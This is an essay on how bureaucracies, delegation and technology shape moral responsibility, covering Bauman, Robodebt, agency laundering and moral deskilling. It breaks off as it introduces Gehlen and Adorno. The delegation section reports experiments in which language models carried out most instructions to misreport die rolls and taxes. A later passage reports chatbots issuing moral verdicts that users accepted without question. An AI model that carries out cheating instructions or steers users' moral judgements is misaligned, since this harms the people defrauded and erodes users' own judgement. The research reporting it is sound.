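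The main argument for impersonal systems is that they treat people equally. A claimant the clerk dislikes gets the same payment as the clerk's cousin. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names drew about 50% more replies than equally good CVs with black-sounding names. Hiding applicants' names from employers prevents them from discriminating on that basis.

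Impersonal rules also let people receive help as a right. In Victorian London, the Charity Organisation Society sent visitors to the homes of poor people to decide whether they deserved help, so applicants had good reason to appear sober and grateful. Someone who meets the conditions for a state pension doesn't have to please anyone to get it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, whereas a private donor can stop giving without one.

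The Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff describes both the value and the limits of this arrangement in *The Needs of Strangers* (1984). His elderly neighbours in London lived partly on pensions that his taxes helped to pay for. Because the money came through the state, they didn't depend on his goodwill. But they also needed company and respect, which nobody can claim as a benefit, and an official can humiliate people even while paying them everything they are entitled to.

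A more practical objection is that decision-makers see only the information recorded in a person's file. When the French employment service tested anonymous CVs in 2010 and 2011, employers who received them became less likely to interview applicants from immigrant families or poor districts. The economists who ran the trial suggested that the firms, which had volunteered, had previously made allowances for problems such as gaps in employment, and could no longer tell when to do so. Removing personal details therefore helps people whose details would have been held against them, but can hurt those whose circumstances would have been taken into account. Weber noted that formal equality does little for people without property, who often want officials to look at their circumstances. Giving front-line officials discretion partly meets that need.

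### Separating people from what they do

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that the murder of Europe's Jews depended on modern organisation and was not a lapse into barbarism. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organisation divides a large act into many small tasks, most of which look harmless.
2. Most workers never see the people whom the whole act affects.
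3. Superiors judge workers by how well they do their tasks, so workers come to see doing the task well as their moral duty.
4. The victims appear in the paperwork as quantities, which make no claim on anyone's conscience.
5. People who would never kill anyone can therefore contribute to mass murder.

The German railway charged the SS passenger fares for taking Jews to the death camps. Children went for half price, and large groups got a discount that a clerk could work out with ordinary arithmetic.

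Bauman relied partly on experiments by the American psychologist Stanley Milgram in the early 1960s, in which participants were told to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake. With the learner in another room, 65% of participants continued to the highest voltage, but only 30% did when they had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate. In another version, someone else gave the shocks while the participant did a related task, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. Bauman would predict these results, but many participants later said they had doubted that the shocks were real, and doubting was probably easier when the learner was out of sight.

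Historians object that many of the killers did see their victims. German forces and their helpers shot about two million Jews, often at close range. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning describes a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen, mostly middle-aged, whose commander ordered them in July 1942 to kill the Jews of Józefów in Poland. The commander offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel able to do it. Only about a dozen men accepted at once, though others dropped out later. The battalion shot about 1,500 people that day.

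Yehuda Bauer, an Israeli historian, added that Bauman neglects antisemitism, since other countries had equally modern bureaucracies and didn't commit genocide. Even Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations and became the standard example of a thoughtless official, turned out to be a convinced Nazi. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, Bettina Stangneth documents how proudly he talked about his wartime work when he lived in Argentina in the 1950s.

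These objections don't refute all of Bauman's thesis. Many of Browning's policemen were badly shaken after Józefów. On later operations, their superiors often had them round people up and load trains while others did most of the killing, and the men found this much easier. Dividing the work helps explain how the Nazi leaders got so much cooperation from people who were less eager to kill the Jews, though it doesn't explain why the leaders wanted to kill them.

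### Blame inside an institution

When a hundred people each do a small part of something terrible, it is wrong to give each of them only a hundredth of the blame, as Ludwig (2025) explains in *Responsibility Magnets and Shelters in Institutional Action*. Suppose ten men beat someone to death. If each man intended the death and his blows were necessary to kill the victim, he is as responsible for it as if he had acted alone.

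Formal roles change this, because people in an institution have to rely on one another. Ludwig imagines the head of an oil company who orders drilling beside a wetland without checking the risk of a spill. The blame falls mainly on the head, whose job included checking. Ludwig calls such roles "responsibility magnets", including jobs that involve supervising people or establishing facts. The workers on the rig are in a "responsibility shelter", since they can't each commission an environmental study before turning on the drill.

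The shelter protects workers who follow instructions only if three conditions hold:

- their role is to carry out that kind of instruction;
- they are entitled to rely on the person who gave it;
- they have no information that makes the harm reasonably obvious.

A concentration camp guard fails the last condition, so "I was only following orders" is no defence. People at the top aren't to blame for a subordinate's wrongdoing if they chose and supervised that person properly, couldn't reasonably have expected the wrongdoing, and act when they find out. Ludwig applies all this only to institutions that their members can reasonably expect to respect moral limits. Knowingly and freely joining an immoral institution is already blameworthy.

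The account gives people a reason to avoid learning too much, since awkward information can end their protection from blame. Ludwig partly deals with this by blaming decision-makers for harm they should have foreseen, and by requiring more care of those with more power. It is harder to say how much middle managers should find out, because they both follow instructions and give them.

### Agency laundering

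People who are responsible for a decision can also use a process to avoid explaining it. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of a lawful business. On their definition, people launder their agency when:

1. they are morally responsible for some matter;
2. they give another person, a process or a machine a part in causing what happens;
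3. they suggest that it has some relevant merit, such as being neutral or reliable;
4. this obscures how much they themselves caused;
5. they therefore fail to account properly for what happened.

For example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but doesn't want to face the people who teach it. The head appoints a committee of colleagues who all want the subject gone. When the teachers complain, the head says the committee decided.

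The head's use of the committee is laundering, even if dropping the subject was the right decision, because the teachers can't challenge the head's real reasons. Rubel and colleagues think being responsible for something largely means owing people such reasons. The head could have delegated the decision without doing wrong, by appointing a balanced committee and defending what it decided.

Rubel and colleagues consider Facebook a clear case of agency laundering. In 2017 reporters showed that its automated system would sell advertisements aimed at people with antisemitic interests. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* recounts that the company promised changes but denied responsibility for what had already happened, citing the system's complexity. Yet Facebook had chosen a system that saved it the cost of having staff approve each advertisement. Philosophers speak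 of a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Someone who launders their agency benefits if others believe such a gap exists.

### Handing tragic choices to machines

John Danaher, who wrote *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some of these gaps are welcome. Imagine a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Danaher's argument has three premises:

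1. Some choices are tragic, because whatever people do, they leave a serious duty unmet.
2. People can deny the conflict, hand the choice to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt, and each of these has costs.
3. A machine can make the choice without suffering, so handing it to a machine costs less than handing it to another person.

Danaher concludes that people should sometimes let a machine decide and accept that nobody is responsible for the result, but only when the choice is tragic and the machine is reliable. Danaher also warns that people who delegate too often may lose moral skill.

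The first premise is plausible even to people who think there is always a best option, because doctors can feel guilty after choosing it. Danaher thinks this feeling is enough for the argument. But other people's discomfort with a tragic choice can be useful. In the early 1960s, a Seattle kidney centre had far more patients than dialysis machines, and an anonymous committee, mostly laypeople, chose among the medically suitable patients. The members considered things like income and churchgoing. The outcry over a 1962 magazine article about them probably helped bring about a 1972 law under which the federal government pays for dialysis for nearly everyone who needs it. If a machine had quietly made the same choices, fewer people might have asked why there were so few dialysis machines.

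The harms in the second premise are real. Danaher gives the example of people who check disturbing posts for social media companies. They spare everyone else from seeing the posts, but suffer serious harm themselves.

The third premise is the weakest, because somebody has to decide what the machine should aim for. Courts in several American states have used software to score how likely defendants are to reoffend, and researchers showed that such scores usually can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once, so the designers have to make a tragic choice of their own. Danaher accepts this but replies that engineers can build a system that doesn't reveal how it weighs the considerations. That might spare the hospital some distress, but a dead patient's family would have even less chance of learning the reasons for the decision, and the secrecy would suit a hospital that wanted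 to launder its agency.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that two farmers can be right to ask an arbitrator to divide a field without being responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. This is a good reply, but the arbitrator is a person who is still responsible for the decision and can explain it.

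A hospital could instead publish a rule for allocating ventilators, with a lottery for patients whom the rule can't separate. The doctor at the bedside would get much of the relief Danaher wants, and identifiable people would still answer for the rule. Danaher thinks lotteries are often suitable, but that some choices, such as how to fund several hospitals, involve too many considerations for a lottery. People usually have enough time to deliberate about those choices and give reasons for them.

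### Experiments on delegating to people

Experiments can show whether delegating reduces blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in groups of four: a decider, a deputy and two receivers. The decider could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for each person, or unfairly, with 9 each for the decider and the deputy and 1 for each receiver. The decider could also let the deputy choose. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to 7 points from the others.

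When a deputy chose the unfair division, receivers punished the deputy and hardly punished the decider. Deciders seem to have expected this, because they delegated three times as often when receivers could punish as when they couldn't. About 40% of deputies chose the unfair division, so a decider who delegated could expect 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points before any punishment, compared with 5 points for choosing the fair division. A decider who chose the unfair division directly would get 9 points before punishment, and would end up with less than 6.6 if receivers took away more than 2.4 on average. In the experiment, deciders earned the most by delegating.

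Bartling and Fischbacher then replaced the deputy with a die that had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. Deciders escaped some blame with the die, but less than with a human deputy. In a version with ten rounds, receivers didn't learn to blame the decider more, and deciders delegated more over time.

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either shared money with a recipient or hired an agent to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants tended to pick the agents who gave least, so they could get a selfish result without choosing it directly.

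Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, found the opposite. People who chose to keep the decision gave less than agents to whom others had delegated it. Selfish people may have preferred to decide for themselves. The two findings are compatible if delegation mainly harms recipients when people can seek out a selfish agent, as they could in Hamman and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

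### Experiments on delegating to machines

Researchers were testing whether people could shift blame onto machines well before chatbots were common. In a 2019 experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), 149 participants solved logic puzzles that determined another person's payment. They could use their own answers or delegate to a human or a machine of equal ability. When the answer was wrong, the people affected gave an average bonus of €1.30 to participants who had relied on a machine and €0.85 to those who had used their own work. When the delegate was a human, the averages were €0.83 for delegating and €0.73 for using one's own work, a difference that was not significant.

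The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It doesn't firmly show that machines absorb more blame than people, because the researchers didn't directly compare the two gaps. It also seems to conflict with Bartling and Fischbacher, in whose experiment deciders did shift blame to human deputies. But those deputies had deliberately chosen to be unfair, whereas the people who got a puzzle wrong had only made a mistake.

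*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether delegation makes people dishonest. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned as many cents as the number they reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it. The first study had 597 participants, and a second with 801 gave nearly the same results.

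| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the lie. Someone can turn a dial towards "profit" without specifying what the machine should do to get it. The 15% figure probably exaggerates the problem, though, because only one of the dial's seven settings, maximum accuracy, counted as honest. A participant who chose a middle setting may not have thought of it as cheating.

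How readily a machine complies also matters. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine to report die rolls. The instructions for machines were no more dishonest than those for humans, but human agents often refused to cheat, even though obeying would have earned them more. Across this experiment and a similar one on tax, Köbis and colleagues report that humans obeyed about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, while four language models obeyed about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. A general reminder about honesty reduced cheating less than an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

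Organisations can therefore lose a safeguard when they automate a job: the conscience of the human subordinate who did it. Bauman thought organisations suppressed this safeguard, and Browning's policemen show how weak it can be. But in these experiments, more than half of the human agents didn't carry out the full fraud.

People also delegate when they have nothing to gain. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked 5,639 participants across two studies to choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A for seven children. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. In the first study, 17% of participants who could delegate the choice to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate it to another participant. In the second, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

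Hüholt and Szech think people delegate partly to escape responsibility. When a donation was real instead of hypothetical, delegation to AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to humans fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Participants who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to AI. This supports Danaher's claim that machines can relieve people of a burden, though people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

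Participants offered an AI delegate also rated AI's moral ability slightly higher when the donation was real, at 2.81 out of 5 compared with 2.63. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as people talking themselves into trusting the machine. But when participants in the first study explained their choice, 44% of those who had delegated to AI said it would decide better, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among the fewer than 30 participants who had delegated to a human, 44% mentioned responsibility. People may not admit to avoiding responsibility, or may not know they are doing it.

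Responsibility also seems to matter in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, the experiment in which people who involved an AI in dividing $10 gave less. About 35% of participants involved ChatGPT, even though this made the experiment much longer and ChatGPT only carried out the transfer, by giving the recipient a payment code. Participants who thought the AI was more responsible were more likely to use it. The more prosocial participants tended to involve the AI, so selfishness alone doesn't easily explain the smaller gifts.

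Other experiments had more favourable results. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where everyone risks losing money unless the group contributes enough. Choosing an agent beforehand may help because it commits people to a plan before they are tempted to let others pay. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people facing a language model were about equally generous whether their partner had chosen to delegate or the model had taken over at random.

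The studies also disagree about whether people are more tempted to cheat when they delegate to machines than to humans. Köbis and colleagues found no difference between the instructions people wrote to machines and to humans about the die. In their tax experiment, people asked machines to declare slightly less of their income than they asked humans to declare, on average 82.9% compared with 85.0%. How vaguely people can phrase a request seems to matter more than whether a human or a machine receives it.

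### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015 and ended in 2019, shows what can happen when officials use an automated process that nobody will take responsibility for. It was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefits fell as their earnings rose. The tax office usually knew only what each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a year. The scheme's software divided this total evenly across the fortnights in that period and compared the average with what people had reported. If the average was higher, the welfare department wrote to ask them to explain. Those who couldn't find old payslips, or never saw the letter, could get a bill based on the average.

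Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then finds a job and earns $1,600 a fortnight for the other 13. That is $20,800 for the year, an average of $800 a fortnight. The student correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the software would count $800 of earnings in each of those fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the software would calculate an overpayment of $350 a fortnight and a debt of $4,550, even though the student owes nothing.

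Averaging works only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Staff had used averages before, but had often contacted employers for the real figures. Robodebt left that task to recipients. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

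The government conceded in court in November 2019 that an average alone could not prove a debt. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

The Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 left this out. According to the Commission, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, didn't ask why the legal position had apparently changed, and so allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected this finding. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averages didn't prove debts. An appeal by the department could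 have produced a public ruling on the whole scheme. The department didn't appeal, and continued to send out bills. In 2018 a law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft.

The scheme left no responsibility gap, because the software did simple division and officials could have predicted its mistakes by hand. It fits Rubel and colleagues' account of agency laundering quite well, since ministers and senior officials defended averaging as a long-established method while failing to account for its legal problems. Ludwig's conditions help to judge each person's responsibility. A new employee in 2016 could reasonably assume that the department's lawyers had approved the scheme. That assumption became harder to defend as complaints came in, and senior officials who knew about the legal advice could not rely on that assumption at all. Colleen Taylor, a compliance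 officer, told her superiors in 2017 that the department was taking money from people who didn't owe it, but they didn't stop the scheme.

In 2024 an official inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former heads of the department, had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times. The code doesn't apply to ministers.

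## Moral worth, moral skill and moral progress

Colleen Taylor saw that Robodebt was taking money from people who didn't owe it, although her job was only to help run it. When an arrangement works as it should, nobody needs to notice anything, which raises other worries. People may deserve no credit for good acts that took no thought, and they may lose the ability to judge for themselves. A society that can easily keep its present norms may also stop finding better ones.

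### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, including children, because honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper did the right thing but that the act had no moral worth, which is the credit an act earns from the reasons behind it. He held that only acts done from duty have moral worth. Drivers who are polite because passengers will rate them are in the shopkeeper's position. A payroll donor who has forgotten about the deduction seems to deserve even less credit, since the shopkeeper at least decides to be honest.

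*Nudges, norms and moral progress* (Ivanković and Kudlek, 2025) illustrates the distinction with Martha, who is terrified of doctors, and her friend George, who goes with her to an appointment. If George goes to calm her, he complies with a moral reason. If he goes because the waiting room is a good place to read a novel, he merely conforms to it, though Martha still has company.

Some philosophers think Kant made too much of this. John Stuart Mill held that someone who saves a drowning person does right even if they hope for a reward. But Mill also thought that motives reveal a lot about a person's character, so he defends the act more than the rescuer's claim to credit. Joseph Raz goes further and finds most people, who never consider killing anyone, more admirable than someone who vividly considers it and decides against it. Ivanković and Kudlek ask why the same shouldn't be true of people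 who do good from habit. The comparison seems right when the habit comes from caring about others, but it doesn't obviously cover a driver who slows down only to protect the car from a speed bump.

### Choosing the arrangement from duty

Frank suggests that people can use moral technologies out of respect for the moral law. Suppose someone believes they owe part of their income to the poor but knows they will be tempted to keep it, so they set up a standing order. The later payments happen without a thought, but they all result from a decision made from duty. Ivanković and Kudlek call this "distant compliance" and think it would be too demanding to require people to have their reasons vividly in mind every time.

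Ivanković and Kudlek also answer an objection that Christian Schubert bases on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's work. On this view, people keep their integrity as moral agents by acting on principle, and a nudge discourages them from actively choosing. Ivanković and Kudlek reply that people often fail to live up to their principles without ceasing to be moral agents, so letting a design settle a few choices can hardly do more damage.

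Frank's reply works only if the commitment lasts. If the donor stops caring after a year and lets the payments continue out of laziness, the original decision still deserves credit and the charity still gets the money, but it is hard to see why the donor should get more credit every month.

### Tools as part of the person

Another reply is that the tool may be part of the person who acts. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind, much as memory is for other people. If so, what someone does with the help of such a tool is their own act, and they can take credit for it.

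In *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, Heersmink (2016) applies this idea to moral decisions and treats it as a matter of degree. A tool is more fully part of someone's thinking if they trust it, always have it to hand, have tailored it to their needs and can use it without thinking about it. It also matters whether information flows both ways. A list of pros and cons that someone keeps rewriting as they decide can extend their moral reasoning. An engineer's code of ethics only supports the engineer's reasoning, because other people wrote the code and the engineer just reads it. Heersmink still holds only the human responsible, since a notebook can't suffer from punishment or enjoy praise.

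In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) discuss whether people deserve less credit when a tool helps them behave well. Their example is Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. Occasionally he controls himself with enormous effort, and his coach praises him. Then he gets a smartwatch that detects his rising anxiety and suggests ways to calm down, and behaving well becomes much easier. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that the watch lets Ilari express his moral agency fully, because ordinary decency no longer takes heroic effort. He may deserve less admiration for his self-control, but no less for wanting to treat his teammates well, which he wanted all along.

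Another of their imaginary devices works out less well. Sari, a dutiful person who is tired of the effort, buys a "moral enhancer" to take over demanding decisions. She still does the right things, but they no longer feel like her own, and she loses the motivation to do them. Telakivi and colleagues are inclined to count a device as part of the agent when it supplies a moral capacity and as an outside obstacle when it suppresses one. This view fits most people's intuitions, but it means someone has to decide whether a device is good for Sari before they can say whether it is part of her.

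### Arrangements that others impose

Neither reply helps much when somebody else imposes the arrangement. A court orders a convicted drunk driver to use an ignition lock, so the driver doesn't choose it from duty. The lock also fails Heersmink's test, since the driver can't adapt it and learns nothing from it except whether the car will start. If the driver would otherwise have driven drunk, he or she earns no credit for driving sober, though it protects other people just as well.

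Drivers who would have stayed sober without an ignition lock still deserve credit when their car has one, but they are harder to identify because careful and reckless drivers now behave alike. Kant's shopkeeper raises the same problem without any technology, since customers can see that his price is fair but not why he charges it.

People can also come to endorse an arrangement they didn't choose. An employee who discovers a default donation, thinks about the charity and decides to stay enrolled has begun to give for a reason, unlike one who never notices the default. The philosophers Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys, whose work Ivanković and Kudlek discuss, similarly object that organ donation defaults work through inaction and so prompt no moral thought.

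How much the motive behind an act matters depends on what the act is for. Engelen and Nys point out that road safety doesn't require pure motives, and a pedestrian has no reason to care why a car stopped. But a birthday card is valuable largely because it shows that the sender remembered, so the recipient loses some of that value if software sends the card automatically.

### Skill and practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that technology can cause moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to notice and judge moral matters because they lack practice. Her argument builds on Aristotle's view that people become good much as they learn a craft. A carer learns to comfort sick people by sitting with them, misjudging what they need and seeing how they react. If a robot takes over, the carer misses those lessons. Vallor has similar concerns about soldiers whose weapons make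 more of the decisions. Drawing on Vallor, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) adds that moral character needs habits of emotional and ethical attention, and that systems built for efficiency may erode these habits.

Aristotle also thought that virtuous people know what they are doing and choose it for its own sake. Frank replies that moral technologies could work as training aids, helping people practise good behaviour until it becomes a habit, and could occasionally remind them why it matters. This may be true of some tools, but the drivers who went back to drunk driving without their ignition locks show that repetition alone isn't always enough.

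A more ambitious reply is that relief from routine choices frees people to think about difficult ones. In Frank's example, an electronic prompt reminds a doctor to greet each patient warmly, leaving the doctor more attention to decide whether a patient with mild dementia is able to refuse life-saving treatment. Ivanković and Kudlek think reflecting on settled obligations can waste effort, and that people also need some of their attention for their own lives. Cosmos Institute's *Authors vs. Characters* quotes the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead's claim that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking.

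The reply is plausible, but part of Frank's case for it is weak. She appeals to ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use and takes time to recover. When 23 laboratories tested this on more than 2,000 people in 2016, they found an effect close to zero. A doctor can still attend to only so much at once, so the prompt may help during the appointment, but there is less reason to think it saves willpower for later appointments. People may also learn to handle hard cases by handling easy ones. A doctor who notices, while saying hello, that a patient seems confused has already begun to assess whether the patient can decide about treatment.

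People also need judgement to decide what to hand over. Cosmos Institute gives the example of a driver who uses cruise control on the motorway but not in city traffic, and asks whether it is especially dangerous to offload the decision about when to delegate. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that if people always delegate the same task first, they may lose that skill while keeping the rest. There is no sure way to prevent this, because the task that frees the most attention is often the most sensible one to delegate. The paper suggests that people who reflect on their own character may notice what they are losing, and may even gain in judgement what they lose in technical skill.

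### How much researchers have measured

Most of the evidence on moral deskilling is conjecture. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 937 papers, 584 of them empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers concerned AI. The review found that philosophical arguments and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral deskilling. It mentions one quasi-experimental classroom study, which found a modest effect that might come from AI displacing reflection and contact with other people. The lack of measurements is striking because the review looked only for harms, but it doesn't show that moral skill is safe, since hardly anyone has tested whether it is.

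There is somewhat more evidence about other skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was not randomized, so other changes at the same time may have contributed to the drop. Research on pilots suggests that automation leaves their manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. If morality is similar, people might still know how to keep a promise but become slower to notice when keeping it would hurt someone.

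Surveys also link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, surveys taken at a single moment can't show that anyone's skill declined. People who dislike thinking critically may use AI more. A better study would measure how well people notice moral problems, give a randomly chosen group a tool that notices the problems for them, and test everyone again without the tool a year later.

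### Handing judgement to a language model

Uses of language models that look alike on the screen can differ in the judgement delegated and in the control kept over information, both of which Mühlhoff considers. The two can vary separately, as these invented examples of a teacher with a pile of essays show.

| The teacher asks a model to | Judgement delegated | Control kept |
|---|---|---|
| List spelling mistakes in essays the teacher has read | Little | High |
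| Look up dates in a subject the teacher doesn't know | Little | Low |
| Suggest marks for essays the teacher then rereads | Much | High |
| Mark essays the teacher never reads | Much | Low |

A teacher who has software grade essays, and so can't justify the marks to a student who complains, comes close to what Mühlhoff calls moral abdication. Drawing on automated grading and the termination of contracts by public authorities, Mühlhoff argues that the design of the software and the way an institution presents it can hide how much judgement people have delegated. The remedy is to keep using language models as tools, with users who still judge independently and can defend the result. This argument is mainly about responsibility, but it also applies to skill, because a teacher who stops reading essays stops practising how to assess them.

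Users can offload beliefs as well as decisions. According to *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, this happens when a chatbot's answer helps cause a belief, the user acts on it, and the belief continues to guide what they think and do. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to help word a complaint to their partner has offloaded only some writing if the chatbot just supplies the words. But if it adds that the partner is inconsiderate, and the user starts an argument because of that and continues to see the partner that way, they have offloaded a belief, which may affect their other beliefs about the relationship. A person who says "research this and I'll decide" has delegated the research but still forms their own belief.

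The account is theoretical, but some people do defer to chatbots in this way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who repeatedly asked things like "am I selfish" and "do I owe her", accepted the verdict without evaluating it, and cut off or confronted relatives as a result. One told the AI, "you're better at the moral math". These conversations don't show whether the users had judged such things better before they began deferring to chatbots.

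*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* also asks whether some beliefs, such as moral commitments, are impossible to offload in principle. A person is supposed to be able to answer for a commitment, which they can't do if their only reason for it is that a chatbot said so. But children take most of their first moral beliefs from their parents and later make them their own, so a borrowed belief can become a real commitment if the person learns to question and defend it.

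### Frank's moral Shangri-La

In Frank's moral Shangri-La, a keyboard senses that an office worker is stressed and about to send a gossipy email. It releases a faint smell of apple pie and suggests a yoga break. The worker never has to struggle with the temptation. By moral progress, Frank means discovering and applying new values or becoming sensitive to new sources of harm, and she considers four ways in which struggle might contribute to it:

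- Guilt can make people reflect. Someone who feels bad about cancelling on a friend may start to wonder whether it is all right to lie about being ill.
- Distress can make people act. Some nurses who can't give patients the care they think is right become whistleblowers.
- Struggle can lead people to different and original answers. Frank's example is nonviolent resistance, which came from movements and leaders in times of great inner conflict.
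- It can prevent complacency, because people who never wrestle with a moral problem may assume that their society is already as good as it can be.

Frank notes that distress can also make nurses numb to ethical problems or lead them to think about leaving the profession. But her two main reasons for rejecting the claim that progress needs struggle are different.

Frank first argues that a moral Shangri-La may have no room for progress, because technology has already made people and their world as good as they can be. She admits that this is too optimistic and that what counts as perfection depends on one's moral theory. A further problem is that designers can only build in the values they already have. If Americans had built a moral Shangri-La in 1950, it would probably have made it effortless to obey the norm against homosexuality, and its inhabitants would have felt as sure of their goodness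 as Frank's do. Frank stipulates that her designers have got morality right, so the example doesn't refute her within the story. But her argument is little use outside it, because the inhabitants couldn't tell from the inside whether their designers had succeeded. Their society has removed much of the guilt and unease that are among the few signs of a moral mistake.

The second argument, that people can make progress in other ways and that technology may help, is better. People who are relieved of routine decisions have more attention for new problems. Consistency can also lead people to apply a value more widely, as when acceptance of gay, lesbian and bisexual people in the United States drew attention to the mistreatment of transgender people. Finally, less struggle may make people happier, which is an improvement in itself on some moral theories. But Frank finds the evidence on whether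 happier people behave better extremely inconclusive.

These routes are possible, but somebody still has to notice that two cases are alike, and transgender people had to campaign for years before most other people noticed. Frank's idea of struggle also covers two kinds of effort that may affect progress differently. Struggling to work out what is right sometimes teaches people a new value, but struggling to do what they already know is right, such as resisting a third drink, rarely does. A society could therefore offload much of the struggle to do what is right without slowing progress much, provided that people kept practising working out what is right.

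### When nudges help

Ivanković and Kudlek argue that a nudge is compatible with moral progress if it improves people's behaviour without making their moral reasoning or beliefs worse. To do this, it must be easy to resist and must not hide the moral reasons for the act. It should also save people mental effort, and it should strengthen a good social norm or weaken a bad one so that its effects can last.

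A hotel sign saying that most guests reuse their towels passes easily, because guests can guess that it is meant to save water and energy. Street lighting that calms people who are about to fight may fail, because few would notice it or know its purpose. Defaults fall in between. Diners who notice that the standard meal is now vegetarian may think about why, while people who become organ donors by doing nothing may never think about it.

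If a nudge greatly increased donations but made donors think slightly less about why they gave, Ivanković and Kudlek would not count it as a clear case of progress under this test, because they don't know how to weigh better behaviour against worse reasoning. It is fair to doubt whether this should be called progress, but the people fed by the donations would readily agree that the nudge was worth using.

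They are too confident about how well nudges work. They cite the 2003 comparison of organ donation defaults, which counted silence as consent, and the average effect of nudges in published studies, which shrinks greatly after correction for failed studies that went unpublished. These problems affect how many nudges pass the test more than they affect the test itself.

Ivanković and Kudlek also worry that a successful nudge might strengthen a norm until nobody dared to question it, which would harm public debate. They reply that some norms, such as the one against slavery, deserve to be rigid, and that governments which use nudges could also hold citizens' assemblies to discuss their aims. The assemblies matter more than this reply suggests, because Ivanković and Kudlek assume that people already agree on the aim, so their nudges help a society live up to the values it already has. Progress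 in Frank's sense, the discovery of new values, would have to come from elsewhere, and public debate is an obvious candidate.

### Gehlen and Adorno

In a February 1965 radio debate, published as *Is sociology a science of man?*, the German thinkers Arnold Gehlen and Theodor Adorno disagreed about whether people should want this kind of relief at all. Gehlen had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, while Adorno, whose father was Jewish, had gone into exile.

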